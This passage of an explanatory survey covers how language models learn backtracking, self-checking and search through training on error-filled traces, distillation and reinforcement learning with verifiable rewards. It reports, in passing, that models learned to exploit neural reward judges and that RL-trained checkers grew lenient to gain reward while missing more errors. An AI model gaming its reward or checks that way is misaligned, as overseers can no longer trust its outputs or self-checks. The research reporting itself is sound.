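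Ye and colleagues first looked at models trained only on correct solutions. Using a simple detector that read the model's internal activity, they could tell with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to compute. When the model had begun a wrong step, the detector flagged it about 60% of the time. So the model's internal activity often showed a mistake right after the model made it, but the model had no way to undo the step.

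In one experiment, whenever the detector found an error, an outside program deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on the hardest problems in one test rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have helped much more, but the model would still have needed luck to write a better sentence.

For their main experiment, Ye and colleagues put the corrections into the training text. Before each sentence of a solution, a program inserted a wrong start with probability r, followed by a special token, [BACK], and then possibly another wrong start with the same probability. The expected number of wrong starts before each correct sentence is

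r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

which is 0.25 for r = 0.2 and 1 for r = 0.5. Each model trained on the same total number of tokens, so a higher error rate meant fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, in the version that put the question first, the results were as follows.

| Probability of a wrong start (r) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% |
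| 0.1 | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% |

Training on text full of errors produced more accurate models, and the models made few errors themselves. Those trained with r = 0.2 used [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues explain this by the errors being spread across many wrong continuations. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and r is 0.5. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still pick a correct one. This explanation depends on the errors being random. If one mistake were much more common than the others, as is often the case with human mistakes, the model could learn to prefer it.

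The training method also mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on the error-filled text with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones. This did not produce the gain under any settings they tried. Training all the parameters did, but it took as much text as pretraining. The model thus needed almost no extra training to detect errors, but finding the right way to continue after one was a separate skill that required much more.

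They also tested a simpler method that could work for real mathematics, where no program can reliably generate mistakes. It inserts a later sentence from the same solution as a mistake, then returns to the correct sentence. This teaches the model not to skip ahead, and it worked nearly as well as the carefully made errors.

The improvement from 78% to 94% is a single result on a synthetic test, and the model had only 124 million parameters, according to Xiang and colleagues, who also report the result. The task is also well suited to backtracking, because an error is apparent as soon as the model names the wrong quantity, and the model only ever has to go back to the start of the sentence.

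### Finding the place to go back to

When a solver discovers an error late, it also has to find the step that caused it. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang et al., 2025) proposed self-backtracking, which trains a model to give an explicit backtrack command. The theory behind a later system explains why it matters so much which step the command returns to.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, call their idealized solver the Diligent Learner. As Beresnev and colleagues summarize it, the solver must propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ, and when a branch turns out to be wrong, it must return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that depth-first search under these conditions avoids exponential growth in the amount of work.

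The earlier example of ten steps, each with a 0.1 chance of being right, shows why. On average, the solver makes nine wrong choices at each step before the right one, or 90 failed branches in total. If each branch fails within ten steps, the solver wastes at most 900 steps, compared with the 10¹¹ steps needed for complete independent attempts. The solver can therefore notice an error late, provided it then knows where the error was.

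The saving from backtracking disappears if the solver doesn't go back far enough. Suppose it takes a wrong step, and each of the next six steps offers three options. A solver that always goes back one step at a time could try 3⁶ = 729 dead ends before it reconsiders the wrong step. Going back too far wastes less work but discards good steps.

Beresnev and colleagues built Pyligent, a training system based on this theory. It first fine-tunes a model on correct solutions so that it has some chance of proposing a valid step. The model then explores from various points along those solutions, starting near the end, where little remains to be done, and working backwards. A checking program labels each branch. Successful branches become examples of how to continue, and each failed branch becomes an example of backtracking to the point where it went wrong.

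The cleanest test of Pyligent is a hidden maze of connected points. The model sees only the exits from its current position and has to reach a goal without stepping on a forbidden point. With 300 training examples, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of the mazes when trained only on correct routes and 76.5% when trained with Pyligent. Almost half of the Pyligent-trained model's backtracks went to exactly the right place.

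This is an extreme case of the missing-thoughts argument. The correct routes came from someone who could see the whole map, and a traveller without the map could reproduce them only by luck. The large gap therefore reflects how useless such routes are as training examples more than how much backtracking helps when the whole problem is visible.

The gains were smaller on tasks where nothing is hidden. Beresnev and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and Pyligent raised its score from 65% to 82% on a mixed set and from 48% to 66% on a hard one. In Blocksworld, where a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks, their results table lists 50.4% for Pyligent and 29.4% for training on correct solutions alone. This is a 21-point improvement, although their abstract reports 13.

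In Blocksworld, Pyligent solved nearly 700 tasks that the comparison models did not, but backtracks contributed to only a little over 11% of them. Most of the benefit must have come from something else in the training, perhaps the additional valid continuations that the model had found while exploring. In Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return, but it usually solved fewer puzzles, so a model can evidently improve at backtracking without choosing better steps afterward.

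Pyligent's search is also only partly learned. When the model generates a request to backtrack, an outside program deletes the failed branch from its context. The model may repeat a failure that is no longer in its context, so the program can leave a short note on what was tried and why it failed. These notes raised the Sudoku scores considerably. In an ordinary trace, the failed attempt stays in the context and serves as that record.

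The Diligent Learner's first condition, a fixed γ, is doubtful as well. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on puzzles where the solver reconstructs a logical circuit and each step is harder than the last. In small models, γ fell faster than linearly with reasoning depth. It fell somewhat less in frontier models. If γ shrinks with depth, the number of failed branches per step keeps rising, and the guarantee no longer holds for long solutions.

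### What a student learns from copying traces

A search trace records both the state of the problem and the route the solver took to it. The decision whether to continue should depend only on the state. In Countdown, for example, the numbers 30 and 12 are one subtraction away from 18 whichever steps produced them. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) warns that a model trained on the growing record of a search may learn to judge by the route instead, which the paper calls history entanglement. The paper proposes blocking the model's access to its earlier decisions each time it makes a new one, so that it can use only the problem itself.

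Models also seem to learn the habits of search more readily than they improve their results. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences containing a varying number of wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, followed by a correct one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, writing an average of 2.45 solutions for the easiest and 5.84 for the hardest. But its accuracy rose by only 2% over the model they had started from. They suspect that the fine-tuning conflicted with the model's earlier reinforcement learning and used too little data.

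Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two open-weight reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. They then fine-tuned four student models on each teacher's traces and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems.

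| Student model | Average score with R1 traces | Average score with gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

All four students performed better when trained on gpt-oss's traces than on R1's, although both sets covered the same problems and every trace was correct. This is surprising because the students had learned to predict R1's traces much more accurately. Li and colleagues found that R1's traces contain a larger share of routine text, such as simple calculations, which lowers the average prediction error. The tokens that remain hard to predict are those where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" for R1 or "Thus" for gpt-oss.

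To compare the teachers' styles, another model labeled each step of their traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% developed the current one. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. After proposing an idea, R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Checks and backtracks made up the small remainder of steps in both cases, so the teachers differed mainly in how long they stayed with an idea.

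The student models showed the same behavior. A Qwen3-8B model trained on R1's traces was also quicker to move from one proposal to the next, and it sometimes proposed a dead end it had already explored. Repeating a dead end is a failure of search in the strict sense, because the earlier attempt was still in the model's context.

Two further experiments suggest that many of R1's branches taught the students nothing. When Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again, students of gpt-oss lost much more accuracy than students of R1, and some of R1's students improved. They also ranked R1's traces by how often words like "perhaps" and "alternatively" appeared. Training on only the half with the fewest such words raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. The difference was not due to length,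 since removing the longest fifth of the traces made the student worse.

Branching is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the teachers, though. The best filter raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.2 points, while its gap to the student of gpt-oss was 5.3 points. The results also don't mean that students should copy traces without any search, because the better traces still contained proposals, checks and backtracks. Even R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved 52% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition.

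A teacher model abandons a line of reasoning because something went wrong in its own attempt. A student trained on the finished trace learns that "perhaps" tends to follow certain kinds of text, whether or not the student would have needed to change course there. The training does not measure whether a new branch helps the student reach an answer.

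## How rewarding correct answers produces checking and backtracking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes that measurement only indirectly, by increasing the probability of whatever the model did in its successful attempts. If the model occasionally checks its work or restarts by chance, and succeeds more often when it does, training makes those behaviors more common without anyone having to write examples of them.

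### From an occasional check to a habit

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a problem against the others in its group. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In four, it happens to check an intermediate result, and two of these four reach the right answer. Two of the other 12 attempts also succeed. With four correct attempts out of 16, GRPO scores each correct attempt +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58.

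| | Attempts with a check | Attempts without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 4 | 12 |
| Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of scores | +2.31 | −2.31 |
| Average score | +0.58 | −0.19 |

On balance, the update raises the probability of the attempts with a check and lowers that of the others. Guo and colleagues write the quantity that GRPO tries to increase as the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

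Here Aᵢ is the score of attempt i, and ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, which limits how much one lucky group of attempts can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

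The formula has no term for checking. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless remark in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the check that caught an error. The difference appears only over many groups of attempts. Useful checks appear more often in successes than in failures, so training makes them more common. Pointless remarks appear about as often in both, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. A habit that tends to accompany success without contributing to it would also become more common.

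How fast a habit grows depends on how common it already is. Suppose the model checks with probability s and succeeds with probability a when it checks and b when it does not. Its expected reward is sa + (1 − s)b. Training shifts the log-odds of checking, ln(s/(1 − s)), and the expected reward rises with the log-odds at the rate

s(1 − s)(a − b)

In the example, s is 1/4, a is 1/2 and b is 1/6, so the rate is 0.0625. If the model checked only once in a thousand attempts and checking helped just as much, the rate would be about 0.0003, nearly 190 times smaller, and 98% of groups of 16 would contain no check. If a model never checks, this kind of training does not make it start. If checking makes success less likely, the rate is negative and checks become rarer.

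### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first public large-scale demonstration was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and used no demonstrations of reasoning. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, but not how to reason. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. They avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

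At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was small, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes but did not keep it close to the base model.

On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common answer from several attempts. The first version of DeepSeek's report gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the lower figure.

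The traces also grew steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the developers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The old limit had probably been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

Guo and colleagues call one episode an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had squared both sides twice to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Around this time, the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reflecting.

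In this famous example, it is unclear whether the model had made a mistake before it restarted, because Guo and colleagues left out the lines between the fourth-degree equation and the restart. The equation itself is correct. It factorises into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and removing the false roots gives the answer.

The traces may also grow longer because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, weights long attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO, in its usual form, divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If two wrong attempts both score −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token of the longer attempt is penalised only a tenth as much, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones.

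When Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing longer and accuracy did not drop. The GRPO formula in *Nature* does not show the division by length, so it is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. Still, longer answers alone are poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

The later DeepSeek-R1 is a less clean test than R1-Zero because its developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational demonstrations. They wanted to fix R1-Zero's poor readability and its mixing of English and Chinese. An intermediate version trained on these demonstrations scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero.

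### What the base models already wrote

Checking and backtracking can appear before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition mathematics questions before any reasoning training and found a fair number of reflections, with words such as "aha" and "wait". In a question about Pascal's triangle, the model broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then wrote a correct formula for the number of entries. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected sometimes. R1-Zero reflected more often, as the arithmetic above predicts for a behavior that was already present and useful.

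*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where the word "wait" comes from. It examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the models still almost never wrote "wait". One of those 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

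In most cases, the word came from training data. Of 14 models whose base models didn't use it, 13 did after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. OLMo-3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, used the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after further training on selected data, including reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

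Reinforcement learning does not always make a model use "Wait" more often, even when the model already uses the word. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait," and then trained it with their own version of GRPO. The word's frequency fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had been reaching the length limit, which could have explained the drop in frequency, but the word also disappeared when the limit was much higher. In this model, using the word evidently did not increase the reward.

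Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded how often "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| | After an inserted error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model responded to errors more often, and its false alarms rose by much less. This fits the mechanism better than a count of the word does, because a check that follows an error is more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

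These findings concern only the word "wait", and a model can reconsider a step without writing it. The models also had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3-Base. But the findings show that a large rise in accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned to reconsider. Some of the rise can come from simpler changes, such as learning to answer in the expected format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored so low partly because it responded poorly to the prompt.

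### The same training, different gains

If reinforcement learning builds on existing habits, two models with different habits should improve by different amounts from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by training two three-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that usually judges attempts with a second trained model instead of a group average. They report that GRPO performed similarly but was less stable.

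Both models started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate result to aim for, and backward chaining is working from the target towards the given numbers, for example by looking for a factor of 75 when the target is 75.

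Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its performance improved as it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little of either throughout. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the behaviors more often overall than the smaller one but still seldom backtracked.

Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It tried one solution after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. So a model can keep searching even after it stops writing the phrases that made the search easy to recognize.

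Counts made by a judging model can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues compared the labels from two such models with human labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. One model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, while the human labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. The other model's labels also showed a rise.

A comparison of two models cannot show that the behaviours caused the difference, because Qwen and Llama also differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems using specified behaviours, fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 examples of each type, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. They call this preparation priming. These are the results for Llama:

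| Priming examples | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Empty chain of thought | about 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real examples | about 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | similar to Qwen |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | same as with correct answers |

The placeholder text result shows that Llama needed more than practice at writing longer responses. The last row is more surprising, but a failed Countdown solution still shows a solver proposing a step, comparing the result with the target and going back, which are the habits Llama lacked. Reinforcement learning could then teach Llama to reach correct answers, since it rewarded only attempts that reached the target. Similarly, the model in *Stream of Search* learned to search from written searches, over 40% of which had failed.

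When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted in models that had learned them together with backtracking alone. This suggests that which behaviours persist through training depends on the other behaviours the model has learned as well as on the task.

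Priming on Countdown solutions might teach little beyond Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical text. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of web mathematics. They built one set from documents that contained the four behaviours and another from documents that had almost none. A model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. During reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama improved about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the set with the behaviours, but improved little after further pretraining on the other set.

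This is strong evidence that the starting habits mattered for these two models on this puzzle. It does not show that every gain requires them, because trying many combinations helps in Countdown but may not help in other tasks. It also does not show that the behaviours can arise from nothing, since Llama had little to amplify and needed imitation training first.

### Learning to leave a dead end

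In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Stanley Wei and Juno Kim (2026) prove a result about the same process in an idealized setting. A solver starts at a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link is two points joined by L parallel edges. A single edge connects each link to the next. One branch ends at the target, and the rest are dead ends.

The model chooses its next edge based on the edge it just crossed and the direction it was going. Pretraining teaches it which edges meet at each point but doesn't make it favor any of them, so it picks at random among all the edges at its current point, including the one it just crossed.

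Supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths then trains the model only on forward moves. It learns to move forward reliably, but not how to back out of a wrong turn. When the model backs through a link and reaches the end nearer the fork, one edge leads further back and L edges lead into the link again, so it continues back with a probability of only 1/(L + 1). If it turns around instead, its training carries it straight to the dead end, and it has to start back again. To leave the branch, it has to choose the backward edge at every link in a row.

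Wei and Kim give the expected search time as of order

W × L^K after training on shortest paths, and W × K after RLVR.

With W = 3, K = 10 and L = 5, the first expression is about 29 million and the second is 30. Both leave out constants that are large here. The paper's step-by-step equations give about 1.6 billion steps to leave one wrong branch of ten links, because each link multiplies the time by (L + 1)²/L, or 7.2, rather than by 5. For RLVR, the paper's simulation with 15 branches of 15 links settled at 4WK, or 900 steps. The same multiple would give 120 steps in the smaller example.

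RLVR works here because the model trains on its own attempts, which include many retreats from dead ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. At first, the training signal can favor the wrong move in the middle of a branch. A model facing backwards there may be retreating from a dead end and should continue, or it may have turned around by accident while heading outward and should turn again. As training makes accidental turns rarer, facing backwards becomes a more reliable sign that the branch has failed, and the model learns to retreat all the way to the fork.

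Imitation can also teach a model to retreat if the examples contain retreats, as the experiments with written-out searches found. When Wei and Kim trained the original model to imitate traces written by the RLVR model, its search time was also of order W × K, so the advantage does not come from reinforcement learning as such. An outside program that stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction helps too. With it, the model trained on shortest paths needs a time of order W × K × L, or 150 in the example.

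The solver in the theorem is very different from a real language model. Its choices don't depend on which target it has to find. It makes no errors, and it recognizes a dead end because no edge leads onward. It always goes back to the same fork, where it picks a branch at random and may pick the failed one again. In mathematics, a language model has to work out that a line of reasoning has failed and how far back to go, and it can keep track of what it has tried.

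The reward also differs from R1-Zero's. On this map, even a random walker reaches the target eventually, so every attempt earns the reward of 1, and only the penalty for length separates good attempts from bad ones. R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its traces grew longer. Wei and Kim expect that a limit on length, which is closer to R1-Zero's training, would have much the same effect as a penalty. The theorem explains convincingly why a model cannot learn backtracking from examples that contain none, but it doesn't show how much a real model gains from RLVR.

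### Reasoning written as a conversation

Checks and restarts in real traces often read like one person interrupting another. Kim, Lai and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. They used a judging model to detect four conversational behaviours in traces from 8,262 problems: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

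The share of traces with questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, its chat counterpart, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace. The difference was 21.3 points for shifts of perspective. QwQ-32B differed even more from its counterpart. R1 also used these behaviours more on harder problems. In a chemistry problem, R1 objected to its own assumption about one of the compounds, while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without any such objection.

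Kim and colleagues go further and describe such traces as simulated debates between voices with different personalities and expertise. To test the judge that identified the voices, they gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers, but a trace has only one writer, so there is no correct number of voices to check the judge's count against.

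They also altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. Using a tool that separates this activity into thousands of features, they found one that was active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this feature while the model solved Countdown problems raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model wrote nearly six more checks and about one more backtrack per trace.

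This is better evidence than a correlation, but the extra checks may not be the main reason for the gain. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining together account for only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest is a direct effect that the model does not explain.

They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to question and contradict itself more often. At step 40 it was listing combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it was writing "Again no luck" and suggesting what "we" might try next. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

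As in the priming experiment, the starting style affected how fast the model learned. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version solved about 38% of the problems and the monologue version 28%. Without fine-tuning, Qwen became more conversational on its own and eventually caught up with the dialogue version. The style mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B, which had gained so little without priming. After 150 steps, it solved 40% of the problems when fine-tuned on dialogues and about 18% when fine-tuned on monologues.

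## Self-verification: how a model checks its own work and when it helps

Reinforcement learning can make a model check its work more often, but a check improves a solution only if it distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones. Only some mistakes are easy to catch this way. Small changes in a checker's error rates have large effects on long solutions.

### What a model does when it checks

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish rethinking, in which a model changes its approach to the problem, from rechecking, in which it tests a result it has already written and proposes nothing new. Rechecks take several forms, and each can miss certain errors.

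| Form of check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Multiply 6 × 6 × 120 again | A wrong set-up |
| Substituting back | Put x = 3 into x² − 5x + 6 and get 0 | Other solutions, here x = 2 |
| Testing a special case | Test the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² with 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 | Cases where the claim fails |
| Solving by a second route | Count the same arrangements in another way | A misreading that affects both routes |

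*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace that shows how little recomputing can prove. The model is counting the ways to shelve three mathematics books and five English books if each subject has to stay together. At one point it writes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct."

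The multiplication is correct, but the count is wrong. The block of mathematics books could go in six places among the English books, but four of those places would split the English books. The two subjects can stand in only two orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Some problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Verifying that 74 + 24 − 36 − 44 = 18 takes three operations, but finding this way to make 18 from the four numbers may mean trying many of the puzzle's 1,152 paths. A completed nine-by-nine Sudoku needs only 27 checks, one for each row, column and block, however long it took to fill in.

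To be sure that the answer to a long multiplication is right, a solver has to multiply again or do a similar amount of other work. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes can also make them in this check.

For questions about the largest or smallest possible value, often only part of the answer is easy to check. In one from the 2026 AIME, two finite sets of integers are cousins if they have the same size, share no members, and can be paired off so that the numbers in each pair differ by exactly 1. The contestant has to find the fewest members that a set with exactly 4,040 cousins can have, which is 107.

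Confirming that 107 members are enough is fairly easy. In a row of k alternate integers, such as 0, 2, 4, each number pairs with the integer just below or just above it. If one number pairs upward, the next cannot pair downward, because both would use the same integer. The only choice is where the pairing switches from down to up, so the row has k + 1 cousins. When rows are far apart, their counts multiply. Rows of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100 integers have 107 members in total and give 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101 = 4,040 cousins.

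This doesn't show whether a set of 106 could also work. Ruling that out requires an argument about every smaller set, which is most of the difficulty of the problem.

Judging an unfinished solution, such as a Countdown state that may be a dead end, can be as hard as finishing it. Proofs are also difficult to check, because an error can be in any line and there may be no final number to test.

### What an imperfect checker does to a solution

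Suppose a solver proposes a step, checks it, and tries again whenever the check fails. If each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the check is perfect, a ten-step solution takes 100 proposals on average. A real checker makes two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a proposal is good, a the probability that the checker accepts a bad step (false acceptance), and r the probability that it rejects a good one (false rejection).

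A share p(1 − r) of all proposals are good and pass the check, and a share (1 − p)a are bad and pass it. The probability that an accepted step is good is therefore

q = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

and n accepted steps are all good with probability qⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 10, the results are as follows.

| False acceptance (a) | False rejection (r) | Accepted step is good (q) | All ten steps are good | Expected proposals |
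|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 91% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 42% | 92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.847 | 19% | 169 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.16% | 53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 |

Even a false acceptance rate of one in ten leaves almost no chance of a correct ten-step solution. Casting out nines, an old classroom test for multiplication, has about this rate. It compares remainders after division by 9, so it never rejects a correct product but accepts about one in nine random errors.

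False rejections mainly waste time. They also lower accuracy somewhat, because after rejecting a good step, the checker may accept a bad one in its place.

The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / a

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a step is good by (1 − r)/a. In the third row of the table, this raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 100 to 9. Longer solutions need a stricter checker. With p = 0.1 and no false rejections, a must be about 0.008 for an even chance of getting all ten steps right in a ten-step solution, and about 0.0008 for the same chance over a hundred steps.

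Checking twice can help a great deal if the two checks fail independently. If each check accepts 10% of bad steps (a = 0.1), the two together accept only 1%, which raises the chance of a correct ten-step solution from 0.16% with one check to 42% with two. But a model that overlooks a mistake once may well overlook it again for the same reason, and then the second check adds nothing.

### When even a weak checker helps

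Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* that checking with unlimited retries improves accuracy exactly when a + r < 1. This follows from the odds formula, because (1 − r)/a is greater than 1 under the same condition. A checker that decides by coin toss has a + r = 1 and doesn't change accuracy, but any checker that does better than chance helps at least a little.

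The theorem assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If repeated failure is a sign that the model cannot do the step reliably, the guarantee requires a more accurate checker. Suppose the first proposal is good 80% of the time, r starts at 0.1, and each new attempt is at least 90% as likely as the last to produce a good step that passes. The simple theorem allows any a below 0.9, while Yu and colleagues' guarantee for this harder case requires a to be below about 0.44.

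Retrying the current step doesn't help if an earlier one was wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore also study trace-back search, which rejects the previous step after m failed attempts at the current one. It improves on simple retrying for long enough problems if two conditions hold. The checker must reject steps more often after a wrong turn than on the right path, and m must be greater than 1/(1 − α), where α is the chance of a rejection on the right path.

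In one of their examples, p is 0.8, a is 0.2 and r is 0.3, so α is 0.4 and m has to be at least 2. After a wrong turn, the checker rejects 80% of steps. With m = 4, their formulas give these accuracies:

| Method | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 80% | 1% |
| Checks with retries | 93% | 25% |
| Checks with trace-back | 91% | 76% |

Trace-back does slightly worse on the one-step problem because the solver sometimes gives up after four rejections when it should have kept trying.

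Yu and colleagues tested the theory on very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The models used no ordinary language and checked their work by marking each step right or wrong. Checking with retries improved accuracy on hard problems for all but the smallest models. Trace-back improved accuracy further in Sudoku, where a wrong number soon produces a visible clash, but not in multiplication, where a wrong partial product looks like any other number.

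Learning to check also improved the steps themselves. In multiplication, several models trained to check their steps solved more problems than models without this training, even when neither group checked its work during the test.

In multiplication, reinforcement learning on correct answers then reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances, so the models became more lenient rather than better at finding errors. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on attempts during training. A false rejection uses up an attempt, so a lenient checker can earn more reward even though it misses more mistakes. The experiments used tiny models on two puzzles, but the same pressure toward leniency exists wherever training limits the length of a trace.

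### How often a check changes the answer

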